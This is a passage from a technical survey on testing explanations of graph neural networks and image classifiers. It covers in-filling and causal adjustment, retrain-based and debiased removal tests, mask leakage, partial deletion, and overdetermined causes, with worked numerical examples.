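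Wu and colleagues hide a random part of each real graph and train the generator to restore it. A contrastive term in the training objective pulls together the encodings of graphs from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. They also train a second network, the discriminator, to tell real graphs from generated ones, and reward the generator for graphs that the discriminator scores as real.

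To score an explanation, they sample many completions, run the model on each and combine the outputs. One example comes from Graph-SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences represented as graphs of linked words. The model had classified a review as negative, and the explanation consisted of the word "weak" and the link from "n't" to "funny". The model's score for "negative" was 0.385 on this fragment alone and 0.913 with 50 completed graphs. In three cases from TR3, the score on the fragment alone stayed at 100, 0 and 0 per cent however many edges of the true shape the fragment included, while the score from completed graphs rose with the number included.

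Completion closed only part of the gap between the scores of fragments and full graphs. It raised the score of the true shapes in TR3 from 0.438 to 0.603 and that of the true digits from 0.408 to 0.552, while full graphs scored over 0.95. A poor generator can also lower the score, as when an ordinary variational graph auto-encoder reduced the digits' score to 0.205.

Graph-SST2 has no ground-truth explanations, so Wu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the training graphs and used it to score how typical a graph looked, with higher scores meaning more typical. Real graphs scored 35.3, random fragments 24.0 and CVGAE's completions 45.8. But completions with random edges also scored higher than real graphs, at 38.8, so CVGAE's high score is poor evidence that its completions are realistic.

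Wu and colleagues also mention that the generator is limited to adding edges between nodes already in the explanation. In the toy molecule, the two bonds of the nitro group join one nitrogen to two oxygens. The only edge left to add would join the two oxygens, so no completion could restore the carbon ring.

### Ranking six explainers

The main experiment tests whether scores from completed graphs rank explainers better than scores from bare subgraphs do. Wu and colleagues used six explainers: two gradient-based ones (SA and Grad-CAM), GNNExplainer, CXPlain, PGM-Explainer and Causal Screening. Each explainer kept its top 15 per cent of edges on TR3 and its top 20 per cent on the other datasets.

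For TR3 and MNIST superpixels, the reference order was based on precision, the share of the chosen edges that belong to the true shape or digit. For Graph-SST2, it came from 70 volunteers, who each chose the best explanations for 10 of 32 film reviews. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation with the reference order, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones.

| Dataset | Bare subgraphs | Completed graphs |
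|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| MNIST superpixels | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.657 | 0.714 |

The removal test did very badly on the first two datasets. On TR3 it gave the explainers the same score, 33.07 per cent, about what a classifier would get by calling every fragment a cycle. On MNIST superpixels it ranked PGM-Explainer second, although only 2.31 per cent of that explainer's edges belonged to the digit. GNNExplainer had the highest precision, 57.75 per cent, but came fourth.

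With six explainers, a correlation of 0.943 means one pair of neighbours is in the wrong order. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders do at least this well, so neither result is likely to be luck. However, parts of the ranking depend on tiny differences. On MNIST superpixels, the six scores from completed graphs range from 10.77 to 12.27 per cent, and guessing among ten digits would give 10 per cent. Two pairs of neighbours are only 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points apart, and reversing both would cut the correlation to 0.77. On Graph-SST2, the rise from 0.657 to 0.714 is the smallest possible for six items without ties.

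The reference orders have problems too. The volunteers' choices measure plausibility, and precision measures agreement with the rule behind the dataset or with a person's idea of what makes a digit. A model could differ from both, and explaining it faithfully would then lower an explainer's rank in the reference order.

Someone checking a single explanation needs a score that works case by case, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Wu and colleagues also correlated the scores of individual explanations with their precision. When subgraphs were scored without completion, most of these correlations were negative. They highlight the improvement for GNNExplainer on MNIST superpixels, where completion raised the correlation from −0.11 to 0.17. They attribute the remaining weak correlations to the generator.

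### Analysis: one fixed model leaves nothing to confound

The objections below are an analysis of Wu and colleagues' equations, not a published result. Suppose we want to know why one trained model made one prediction. The training data and weights are the same in every test run, so they can't create a correlation between subgraphs and predictions. The explainer is the only part of D that can still vary, as it did in the comparison of six explainers. It affects which subgraph we feed to the model, but the output for a given subgraph is the same whichever explainer chose it. This matches the appendix that defines D, where the prediction is f_W(G′), a function of only the weights W and the subgraph G′.

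It follows that

P(Y | do(G′ = s)) = f(s).

The removal score is already the result of an intervention, as Janzing and colleagues' argument about program inputs implies. The 0.21 for the bare house is the true effect of feeding the network a bare house. But people usually want to know how much the house contributes in an ordinary graph, which requires a different experiment.

The strangeness of the fragment may still be a problem, but it is a mediator rather than a confounder, because deleting bonds makes the graph strange and that strangeness changes the output. The removal test measures the total effect of the deletion, including the part that comes from strangeness. Its critics want to exclude that part.

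*NICE* (2026) supports this picture. It found that the internal representations of GNNs shifted even when the test graphs came from perfectly correct explanations, so the shift does not depend on the explanation being wrong. The paper attributes the shift to masking itself, which shrinks the messages that nodes pass along edges.

### Analysis: the adjustment cancels out

The front-door formula makes no difference for a fixed model either. The model receives the completed graph g and nothing else, so its output doesn't depend on which subgraph g came from. That makes P(Y | g, s′) equal to f(g) for every s′, and the inner sum becomes

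Σₛ′ f(g) · P(s′) = f(g) · Σₛ′ P(s′) = f(g),

because the probabilities P(s′) add up to 1. What remains is

Σ_g P(g | s) · f(g).

The adjustment gives the same score as plain in-filling, which completes the subgraph in realistic ways, runs the model on the results and averages the outputs. Suppose a subgraph has two possible completions, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the model outputs 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Plain in-filling gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The adjustment also averages over subgraphs, here two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The model's output for the first completion then averages to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.9, and its output for the second stays at 0.5 in the same way. The score is therefore still 0.8, and it would be 0.8 with any other probabilities for the subgraphs.

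Wu and colleagues deny that the two methods are equivalent. They compare their formula with FIDO, a 2019 method for explaining image classifiers that replaces regions of a picture with plausible content, and argue that FIDO is biased because it leaves out the adjustment. Their algebra is correct if the output can depend on the original subgraph as well as on the completed graph, but a fixed model's output depends only on the completed graph. They also define the final score, in their diagram of the generator, as the average probability over the completed graphs, which is plain in-filling.

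Applying the adjustment literally could also distort the score. A completed graph always contains the subgraph it came from, so some combinations of subgraph and completed graph never occur, which violates the extra requirement in Javidian and Valtorta's version of the theorem. In the example, suppose the second subgraph isn't part of the first completion. A program that skipped the missing combination would give the first completion 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 instead of 0.9, and the score would fall to 0.53 even though the model was the same. Using f(g) for the missing combination would bring the score back to 0.8.

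### Analysis: does the generator meet the front-door conditions?

The adjustment could still be useful where D does vary, if the completed graph satisfies Pearl's conditions. It satisfies the first, because the model sees only the completed graph and the subgraph can't affect the output any other way. But Wu and colleagues meet this condition by adding the completed graph to the experiment. An ordinary removal test doesn't involve one, whereas tar is in a smoker's lungs whether or not anyone measures it.

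The second condition rules out open back-door paths between the subgraph and the completed graph. CVGAE's encoder takes both the full graph and the subgraph as input, and the full graph also helps to determine the subgraph. This creates the path G′ ← G → G*, through which information about the removed part can leak into the completion. An explanation that missed the house could then score highly because the completion restored it.

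When Wu and colleagues removed the contrastive term, which makes the encodings carry information about the class, the gain from completing the true TR3 shapes fell from 0.165 to 0.068. They take this as support for their design, but it may also mean that some of the gain comes from class information the generator has learned rather than from the fragment under test.

The third condition also fails if the training data vary. The generator and the model both learn from these data, so a path runs from the completed graph to the training data, then through the weights to the prediction. Holding the subgraph fixed doesn't block this path. Wu and colleagues omit the arrow from D to the completed graph because, they argue, completions follow the data distribution. But the generator learned that distribution from the training data, which are part of D.

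According to Pearl, no formula can recover the effect from recorded data if a hidden common cause links the treatment to a mediator that it affects directly. Guo and colleagues offer methods for this case, but the methods require recorded proxies for the hidden cause and assumptions that can't be tested with data. None of this is needed for one fixed model. Adjustment would serve a purpose if the training data varied, but a generator fitted to the same data doesn't meet the conditions for it.

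### When D does vary

The diagram is most defensible when applied to a population of trained models, where D is a genuine confounder. The training settings were a confounder in the same way in the comparison by Karimi and colleagues.

Suppose that, in a large set of networks, half output 0.9 for two molecules, A and B, and the other half output 0.5 for both. The explainer returns the nitro group for the first half and the carbon ring for the second. A generator trained on separate data completes the nitro group into A three times out of four and into B otherwise, and does the reverse with the ring. Since no network distinguishes A from B, the choice of fragment has no effect, and the average output is 0.7 for either fragment. But in the pooled records, the nitro group always appears with 0.9 and the ring with 0.5. Plain in-filling, which uses the pooled average for each molecule, therefore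 estimates an average output of 0.75 for the nitro group, while the front-door formula gives the correct 0.7.

So the adjustment can be useful, but the 0.7 is an average across networks and doesn't explain why a particular network output 0.9. Anyone who has all the networks can also skip the formula, run them on the same completed graphs and average the outputs. Wu and colleagues' own experiments used a single trained classifier for each dataset.

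### What realistic inputs gain and cost

Testing on realistic inputs can still be worthwhile, whether or not removing part of an input introduces a confounder. If a network classifies nearly every fragment as a cycle, we can learn little from its outputs for fragments about how it classifies whole graphs. Completing the fragments is a reasonable way to learn more.

Later researchers have applied the same idea to the search for explanations. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists several explainers designed to stay close to the training distribution, including MixupExplainer, which uses graph augmentation, and D4Explainer, which uses a generative model. Another, ProxyExplainer from *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2024), uses two auto-encoders to create realistic stand-in graphs and builds them into the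 information-based objective that many GNN explainers share.

However, in-filling can give a fragment a high score because of what it normally appears with, even if the model doesn't use the fragment itself. A generator that fills in whatever usually accompanies a fragment is doing conditional averaging, the method that gave two fifths of the credit to an unused feature in the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

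Fang, Liu and colleagues (2023), three of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, make much the same objection in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*. They say that in the Mutagenicity dataset, molecules with a harmless chlorine atom always carry an amino group, NH₂, which is mutagenic. A generator that starts from the chlorine tends to add the amino group, so the chlorine gets a high score for mutagenicity. In their example, the removal test also fails on this fragment, because the GNN classifies the bare carbon–chlorine pair as mutagenic.

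Fang and colleagues also reran the 2022 method from its public code as a baseline in their own test. They ranked six explainers by recall, the share of the true explanation's edges that an explainer finds, and counted how many of the 15 pairs of explainers each scoring method put in the right order. Guessing would order half the pairs correctly on average.

| Dataset | Bare subgraphs | Completed graphs |
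|---|---|---|
| BA3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MNIST superpixels | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The method did a little better when Fang and colleagues compared the scores of individual explanations with recall on four node-classification datasets. On three of them, scores from completed graphs agreed with recall more closely than scores from bare subgraphs did.

In the 2022 experiments, completed graphs ordered 14 of the 15 pairs correctly on both TR3 and MNIST superpixels, equivalent to 0.93 in this table. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Fang and colleagues replaced two of the six explainers, used a different classifier for TR3 and measured recall instead of precision. But a scoring method that falls from 0.93 to 0.20 on the same dataset after such changes isn't reliable enough to choose between explainers.

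## How else can removal tests be repaired?

Completing a fragment is one way to avoid running a model on inputs unlike its training data. Researchers have also tried training the model on reduced inputs, or deleting so little that the input stays ordinary. These repairs differ in which model they run and on which inputs.

| Repair | Model | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on reduced inputs | A new or fine-tuned model for each explainer | The input without the explanation |
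| Filling in from nearby pixels | The original | The image with local averages in the gaps |
| Random partial deletion | The original | The input without a few random parts |
| Mixing | The original | The explanation joined to the rest of another graph |
| Random masking during training | The original, or one fine-tuned copy for all explainers | A reduced input of a kind seen in training |

### Retraining on reduced inputs

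The best-known repair is RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The explainer scores every pixel of every training and test image, and the tester replaces the top-scoring pixels in each image, say 30 per cent, with the average colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts in the explainer's favour, because the new network couldn't get the same information elsewhere in the images.

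Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show why retraining matters. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of intact images correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53 per cent. So more than four fifths of the drop came from the unfamiliar inputs, not from lost information.

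They then tested 18 explainers on three image datasets. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than choosing pixels at random. VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad did far better than random. Both combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image.

The obvious objection to ROAR is that the retrained network isn't the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This inference can fail. Suppose feature x₁ always equals the label, x₂ equals it 80 per cent of the time, and the trained model ignores x₁ and outputs x₂. The correct explanation is x₂. If we remove x₂ and retrain, the new model can use x₁ and is always right, so the correct explanation gets the worst possible score. If we remove x₁ instead, the retrained model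 is right only 80 per cent of the time, so the false explanation scores better. ROAR therefore measures a property of the data, namely which features hold information about the label that the rest of the input lacks.

*GInX-Eval* adapts the procedure to graphs. It removes the top-ranked 10 per cent of edges from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the existing GNN on the reduced graphs, and records 1 minus the fine-tuned model's test accuracy. It repeats this at 20 per cent, 30 per cent and so on. Because fine-tuning starts from the original weights, the new model may stay closer to the original than it would under ROAR, though this isn't guaranteed.

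The paper tests the procedure on artificial graphs that contain either a house or a grid. One fake explainer ranked the edges of these shapes first, and another ranked them last. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell for both. With fine-tuning, accuracy changed as it should, falling sharply for the correct ranking and not at all for the reversed one.

The paper reports that Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, PGExplainer and two other methods were no better than a random ranking on the full set of datasets. But on every dataset with known explanations except Benzene, removing random edges did about as much damage as removing the correct ones. A test that gives correct and random answers such similar scores is weak evidence that an explainer is no better than random. The paper also later lists PGExplainer among the methods that score well.

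### Masks that reveal the class

Another problem with retraining is that the explainer's choice of pixels to hide may depend on the class, so the new network can learn to predict the class from the shape of the hidden region. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already noted that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained model extra cues.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cat and dog photographs, each with two corner pixels that are grey in every picture. An explainer returns the left corner pixel for cats and the right one for dogs. To test sufficiency, we keep only the returned pixel, paint the rest white and train a new classifier. It learns that grey on the left means cat and grey on the right means dog, so it classifies every picture correctly. The explanation gets a perfect score although the pixels in it are meaningless.

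Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) separate the two kinds of information in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Write C for the class, M for the mask and X′ for the altered image. Then

I(X′; C) = I(C; X′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | X′).

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained network can use. The first term on the right is the information the altered image adds once we know the mask, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once we have seen the altered image. With grey corners on a white background, we can read the mask off the altered image, so the third term is zero. The equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1 − 0, so the whole bit of information about the class comes from the mask.

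In ROAR, the leak lowers the scores of good explainers. Rong and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explainer marks the object, but removing it leaves a hole in the same place. The retrained network can still classify the picture correctly, so the explainer gets a bad score.

They also measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one explainer, a network trained only on the masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. They note that Jethani and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021 for explainers that are themselves trained networks.

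Graphs can leak information in a similar way. *GInX-Eval* compares deleting edges with setting their weights to zero, which leaves them in the graph's list of edges. After fine-tuning, the drop in accuracy was on the order of a tenth with deletion, but only about a hundredth with zero weights. The paper concludes that deletion is better because the network can still learn from edges whose weights are zero.

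Rong and colleagues propose making it hard to detect which pixels were removed. Their method, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side with the pixel get a weight of 1/6 each, and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves for all of them together.

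This made the test more consistent. With a fixed filling colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight explainers, with a correlation of −0.01. ROAD's filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also brought the rankings with and without retraining into agreement, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders of removal. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining, which cuts the time to test one explainer from 65 minutes to 33 seconds and, more importantly, means that the test uses the original model instead of a retrained one.

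### A bias towards blurry explanations

Agreement between tests is reassuring only if they don't share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026), Song, Cha and Seo found a bias that ROAR and ROAD share. They blurred attribution maps before testing them, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't have added information about the model.

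The blurred maps may still not have been worse explanations. If a map is a noisy estimate of what the model relied on, smoothing can bring it closer to the truth without adding information. Comparing two random explainers gives clearer evidence, because neither uses the model. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs and retrained. Accuracy was 71 per cent when they removed scattered pixels and 28 per cent when they removed a single rectangle. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so removing scattered ones destroys little of it.

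*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported an earlier sign of this bias. Smoothing a method's maps was enough to bring its ROAR result level with those of methods with smoother maps. In the original ROAR tests, Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. The shape of the mask may therefore explain some of their lead over scattered random pixels. Song and colleagues tested only images, so it is an open question whether graph tests favour compact clusters of edges in the same way.

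### Deleting only a little

Removing less is the simplest way to keep both the model and the input close to normal. Zheng and colleagues proposed this for GNNs in 2023, partly because testers often can't retrain the model they are given. To test necessity, their method deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁ and leaves the rest of the graph alone. To test sufficiency, it keeps the whole explanation and keeps each remaining edge with probability α₂. It runs the original model on many such graphs and averages the results. Setting α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 gives the ordinary fidelity scores, but the experiments used α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9.

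Take the nitro group with its two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. With α₁ = 0.1, both bonds survive in 81 per cent of the samples, one in 18 per cent and neither in 1 per cent. The model f outputs 0.90 for the intact molecule and 0.05 without both bonds. Suppose it outputs 0.60 when one is missing. The average output is then

0.81 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.84,

and the necessity score is about 0.06, compared with 0.85 for full deletion. A low number is no problem if we only want to rank explanations. But suppose either bond alone were enough to keep the output at 0.90. The score would then fall below 0.01, because the method almost never deletes both. Small deletions keep the input realistic at the cost of missing causes that can stand in for each other.

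To test the method, Zheng and colleagues took graphs with a known motif, such as a ring attached to a tree, and made explanations of varying quality by dropping motif edges and adding others. A good necessity score should fall as an explanation gets farther from the motif, so its ideal correlation with that distance is −1. They used four datasets, with two kinds of GNN for each. With partial deletion, the correlation was −0.99 or −1.00 in seven of the eight cases. With the ordinary score, it had the wrong sign in four cases and was only −0.19 on MUTAG with one of the networks.

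In the remaining case, a tree with grids attached, both scores ranked the explanations exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the network, which was designed to classify whole graphs, generalised poorly on this node classification task. If so, it may not have relied on the grids, and a low score for them could be correct.

### Joining an explanation to another graph

Another repair is to attach the fragment to part of another graph. *MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) does this to find explanations rather than to score them. It picks a second graph at random and uses the explainer to identify the important part of each graph. It removes that part from the second graph, attaches the first graph's explanation to what is left with a few random edges, and runs the original GNN on the result. It then adjusts the explainer so that the prediction for the mixed graph matches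 the first graph's label.

Zhang and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the explainer scores a random motif edge above a random other edge. On artificial graphs that contain a house or a ring, mixing raised GNNExplainer's AUC from 0.66 to 0.87 and PGExplainer's from 0.68 to 0.92. The gains on MUTAG were smaller, from 0.54 to 0.61 for GNNExplainer and from 0.84 to 0.87 for PGExplainer. On most datasets, the network's representations of mixed graphs were also closer to those of the original graphs than its representations of bare motifs were. On the house-and-ring graphs, the cosine similarity to the originals was 0.58 for bare motifs and 0.90 for mixed graphs.

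The method assumes that the leftover part of the second graph carries no information about the label. Zhang and colleagues call this safe because they pick the graph without looking at its label. But early in the search, the explainer hasn't yet identified the important parts of a graph. If it misses a nitro group in the second molecule, the mixed molecule will look mutagenic whatever the first one contributes. Their proof that mixed graphs follow the data distribution has a similar gap, since it assumes that the explanation is already correct and that explanations occur independently of their surroundings.

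Mixing does avoid one problem with generated completions. A generator that starts from a chlorine atom tends to add the amino group that usually comes with it, so the test attributes the amino group's effect to the chlorine. Mixing takes the surroundings from a randomly chosen molecule, so they don't depend on the chlorine. This is close to marginal averaging for Shapley values and has the same drawback that some combinations could never occur in real data.

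### Training with random masks

Retraining leaks the class because the explainer chooses the masks. Masks chosen at random can't encode the class. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) states that the mutual information between class and mask, I(C; M), is zero when the two are independent. In the cat-and-dog example, a classifier trained on random masks would see each grey corner equally often with both animals, so it could only guess.

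Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed in 2021 that developers train the model itself on randomly masked inputs, so that the masked inputs in a removal test are no longer unfamiliar to it. The tested model is then the same one people use. This requires control over training, so it can't help with a model already in use.

For existing models, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) combine random masking with partial deletion in *F-Fidelity*. They copy the model and fine-tune the copy on training inputs with up to a fraction β of their elements removed at random. One copy serves for all explainers. They then delete random elements from inside the explanation to test necessity, or from outside it to test sufficiency, and record how often the copy still gives the right label. They never delete more elements than the copy saw missing during fine-tuning. For an input with n elements and an explanation of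 size s, the share of the explanation they delete is

α⁺ = min(α, βn/s).

Suppose an image has 100 patches and the explanation contains 40 of them. With α at 0.5, the method would delete half of the explanation, or 20 patches. But with β at 0.1, the copy was trained on images with at most 10 patches missing, so the method deletes only 10, a quarter of the explanation.

*F-Fidelity* also contains the most direct comparison of these repairs. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to an explainer's maps, which gave them six versions whose order of quality they knew in advance. The table shows how well four necessity tests recovered this order on two image datasets. The signs are reversed from those in the paper, so 1 means the correct order and −1 means the opposite order.

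| Dataset and starting maps | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial deletion | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR did worst, and for Grad-CAM it ranked the noisier maps higher. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage and possible trouble in retraining. Leakage would fit the Grad-CAM result, since Grad-CAM's smooth masks can outline an object and noise breaks up the outline. Partial deletion, which needs no training, matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows.

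The team that ran this comparison also designed two of the four tests. The main experiments cover images, sensor readings and text but not graphs, and the known order is correct only if the starting maps were faithful. For text, plain removal was already nearly perfect. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether a model stays accurate under random deletions before choosing a test. If it does, plain removal is enough.

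Training on random masks also leaves one way for information about the label to leak. Suppose two pixels each match the label 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other given the label. If a classifier trained on random masks sees only one of them, it will go by that pixel and be right 60 per cent of the time. But an explainer that knows the label can show whichever pixel matches it. The probability that neither matches is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the classifier is now right 84 per cent of the time. The explainer has passed on information about the label by choosing which pixel to show, even though the classifier could not have learned a code from the mask's position.

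Fine-tuning can also change what the model relies on. Suppose again that f = x₁ and that x₂ always equals x₁. A copy fine-tuned on inputs with x₁ sometimes missing will learn to use x₂, which f ignores, as a backup. Deleting x₁ then no longer changes the copy's answer, so the correct explanation of f gets a necessity score of zero. In the image experiments, the noisy maps scored lower, so the pixels that mattered to the original network must mostly have mattered to the copy too, but the copy may still have learned some new backups. If a feature fails a necessity test on the copy, the test can't show whether f never needed the feature or only the copy learned to do without it.

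## Why can one prediction have several correct explanations?

One prediction can have several correct explanations because the input may contain two or more causes that would each have produced it alone. This is called overdetermination. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if a molecule has a nitro group, an amino group, or both. When a molecule has both, each group is sufficient for the output but neither is necessary, because deleting one leaves the other and the output stays at 1.

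### One group or both?

Compare a second model that outputs 1 only when both groups are present. It also gives this molecule a 1, but deleting either group turns the output to 0. An explanation should distinguish this AND model from the OR model above. Shapley values don't, if a missing feature counts as zero:

OR: v(∅) = 0, v({A}) = v({B}) = v({A, B}) = 1, so φ_A = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = ½

AND: v(∅) = v({A}) = v({B}) = 0, v({A, B}) = 1, so φ_A = ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = ½

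B also gets one half in both models. A group gets credit in the OR model when it is added first and in the AND model when it is added last, but averaging over the two orders removes this difference.

Averaging over real data instead of using zeros changes the scores but doesn't fix the problem. The scores still add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, and two interchangeable features still split that difference equally. Suppose A and B occur independently, each in 20 per cent of the OR model's molecules and 60 per cent of the AND model's. The average output is then 0.36 for both models, and A and B each score 0.32 in both.

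We can distinguish the models with removal tests if we keep the necessity score (Fid₊, ideally high) separate from the sufficiency score (Fid₋, ideally low).

| Model | Explanation | Fid₊ | Fid₋ | Fid_Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The combined score Fid_Δ is the same for both models. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) holds that a good explanation should be both sufficient and necessary, but this standard doesn't distinguish the models either, because only "A and B" meets it for each. That explanation leaves nothing out, but a chemist couldn't tell from it whether removing one group would be enough to change the prediction.

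### Disagreements that only look like overdetermination

Two explanations of a prediction can also disagree when nothing is overdetermined, for example if a fragment triggers a different cause from the one active in the full graph. This may have happened in Fang and colleagues' chlorine example, where the network classified a bare carbon–chlorine pair as mutagenic, although the amino group may have produced that label in the whole molecule. *On Consistency in Graph Neural Network Interpretation*, by Zhao, Luo and colleagues, makes the general point that a model can give two inputs the same output for different reasons. A simple test would delete the amino group from the whole molecule and keep the chlorine. If the label changes, the chlorine was sufficient only in isolation.

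Explanations may also differ because the explainer's search ended in different places. GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, so two runs can produce different final masks. Both may be sufficient, in which case the prediction really is overdetermined, or one may be a poor solution. Running the model with each mask applied helps to tell which.

Finally, the explanations may come from different models that are equally accurate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) calls this "explanatory multiplicity" and argues that even faithful post-hoc explanations can be arbitrary, because they depend on which model training happened to produce. This is a serious problem for anyone using an explanation to learn about the world. It matters less to someone asking about a particular model in use, because that model's explanation can be correct even if another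 model would have needed a different one.

In networks that produce their own explanations, the model and the explainer change together. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) traced the disagreement between training runs of such networks to redundancy in the explanations, which arises because the training objective does too little to keep them short. Combining several networks reduced the harm, but agreement after pooling doesn't establish what any one network relied on.

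### Causes with a backup

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual cause" that applies to single events, including overdetermined ones. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use a modified version with three conditions. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
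2. Some other value of X would have prevented the outcome, perhaps while we hold certain other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

In the AND model, changing either A or B prevents the output, so each is a cause. In the OR model, changing A alone doesn't prevent the output because B is present, even if we hold B at its actual value. We have to change both, so the actual cause is the pair. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, follow Halpern's convention that part of a cause is also a cause, so we can say that A and B each caused the output.

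A minimal sufficient set is one that keeps the prediction but would no longer do so if we dropped any member. The OR model has two such sets, {A} and {B}, but the definition gives it only one cause, made up of A and B together. The AND model has two causes, A and B, but only one minimal sufficient set, {A, B}.

A related score, the degree of responsibility, differs between the two models. It equals 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest actual cause that contains the feature, so each group scores ½ in the OR model and 1 in the AND model. However, the score can be the same for features that play different roles. If the rule is "A, or both B and C" and all three are present, the smallest actual causes are {A, B} and {A, C}, so all three features score ½, although only A is enough on its own.

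Overdetermination also has a lopsided relative, preemption, in which one cause does the work and a backup stands ready. Imagine a building with two smoke detectors. The main one starts the sprinklers and blocks the relay through which the backup would have started them:

relay = backup × (1 − main)

sprinklers = main + relay

When smoke sets off both detectors, the relay stays at 0 and the sprinklers run. Disconnecting the main detector wouldn't stop them, because the relay would switch to 1. But if we hold the relay at its actual value of 0 and disconnect the main detector, the sprinklers stay off. So the main detector is an actual cause. The backup isn't, because disconnecting it makes no difference whatever else we hold fixed, and the pair of detectors fails the third condition.

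These equations compute an OR of the two detectors, since the sprinklers run if either one goes off. One network could compute A-or-B by taking the larger of the two values, and another could compute it through a relay. A and B play the same causal role in the first network, but A preempts B in the second. Both networks would give the same output for every combination of present and absent groups, so we can't tell which one we have by removing groups from the input. We would need to intervene on the relay inside the network.

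A minimal sufficient set would have been enough to produce the prediction, but it may not be what produced it. Chockler and colleagues model an image classifier as a set of pixels with arrows straight to the output. Because there is no intermediate variable to hold fixed, their model can't distinguish a preempted backup cause from one that contributed equally.

A set of pixels that is enough for a label when the rest of the picture is masked may not be enough when more of the picture is visible. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a small set of pixels was sufficient for "ladybug" with everything else masked. Adding a few more pixels from the same picture (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 20) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The label for the full picture was "ladybug" again.

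### How many sufficient sets do real inputs have?

The number of sufficient sets researchers have found in text, DNA and images depends heavily on how they define "sufficient" and "separate". In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) look for sets of features that keep the model's output above a chosen threshold when all other features are masked. Their program masks features one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the output least. It then restores features, starting with the last one masked, until the output passes the threshold. It masks this restored set for good and searches the rest of the input for another, stopping when the remaining features can no longer bring the output up to the threshold. The researchers prove that this method returns each alternative separately for suitable OR-like models and one combined set for AND-like models.

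They applied the method to a network that predicts how highly a beer reviewer rated the aroma. Most reviews with strongly positive or negative predictions had one or two sets, and the median set contained 3.9 per cent of the words. For networks trained on 422 datasets to predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA, each sequence generally had only one set.

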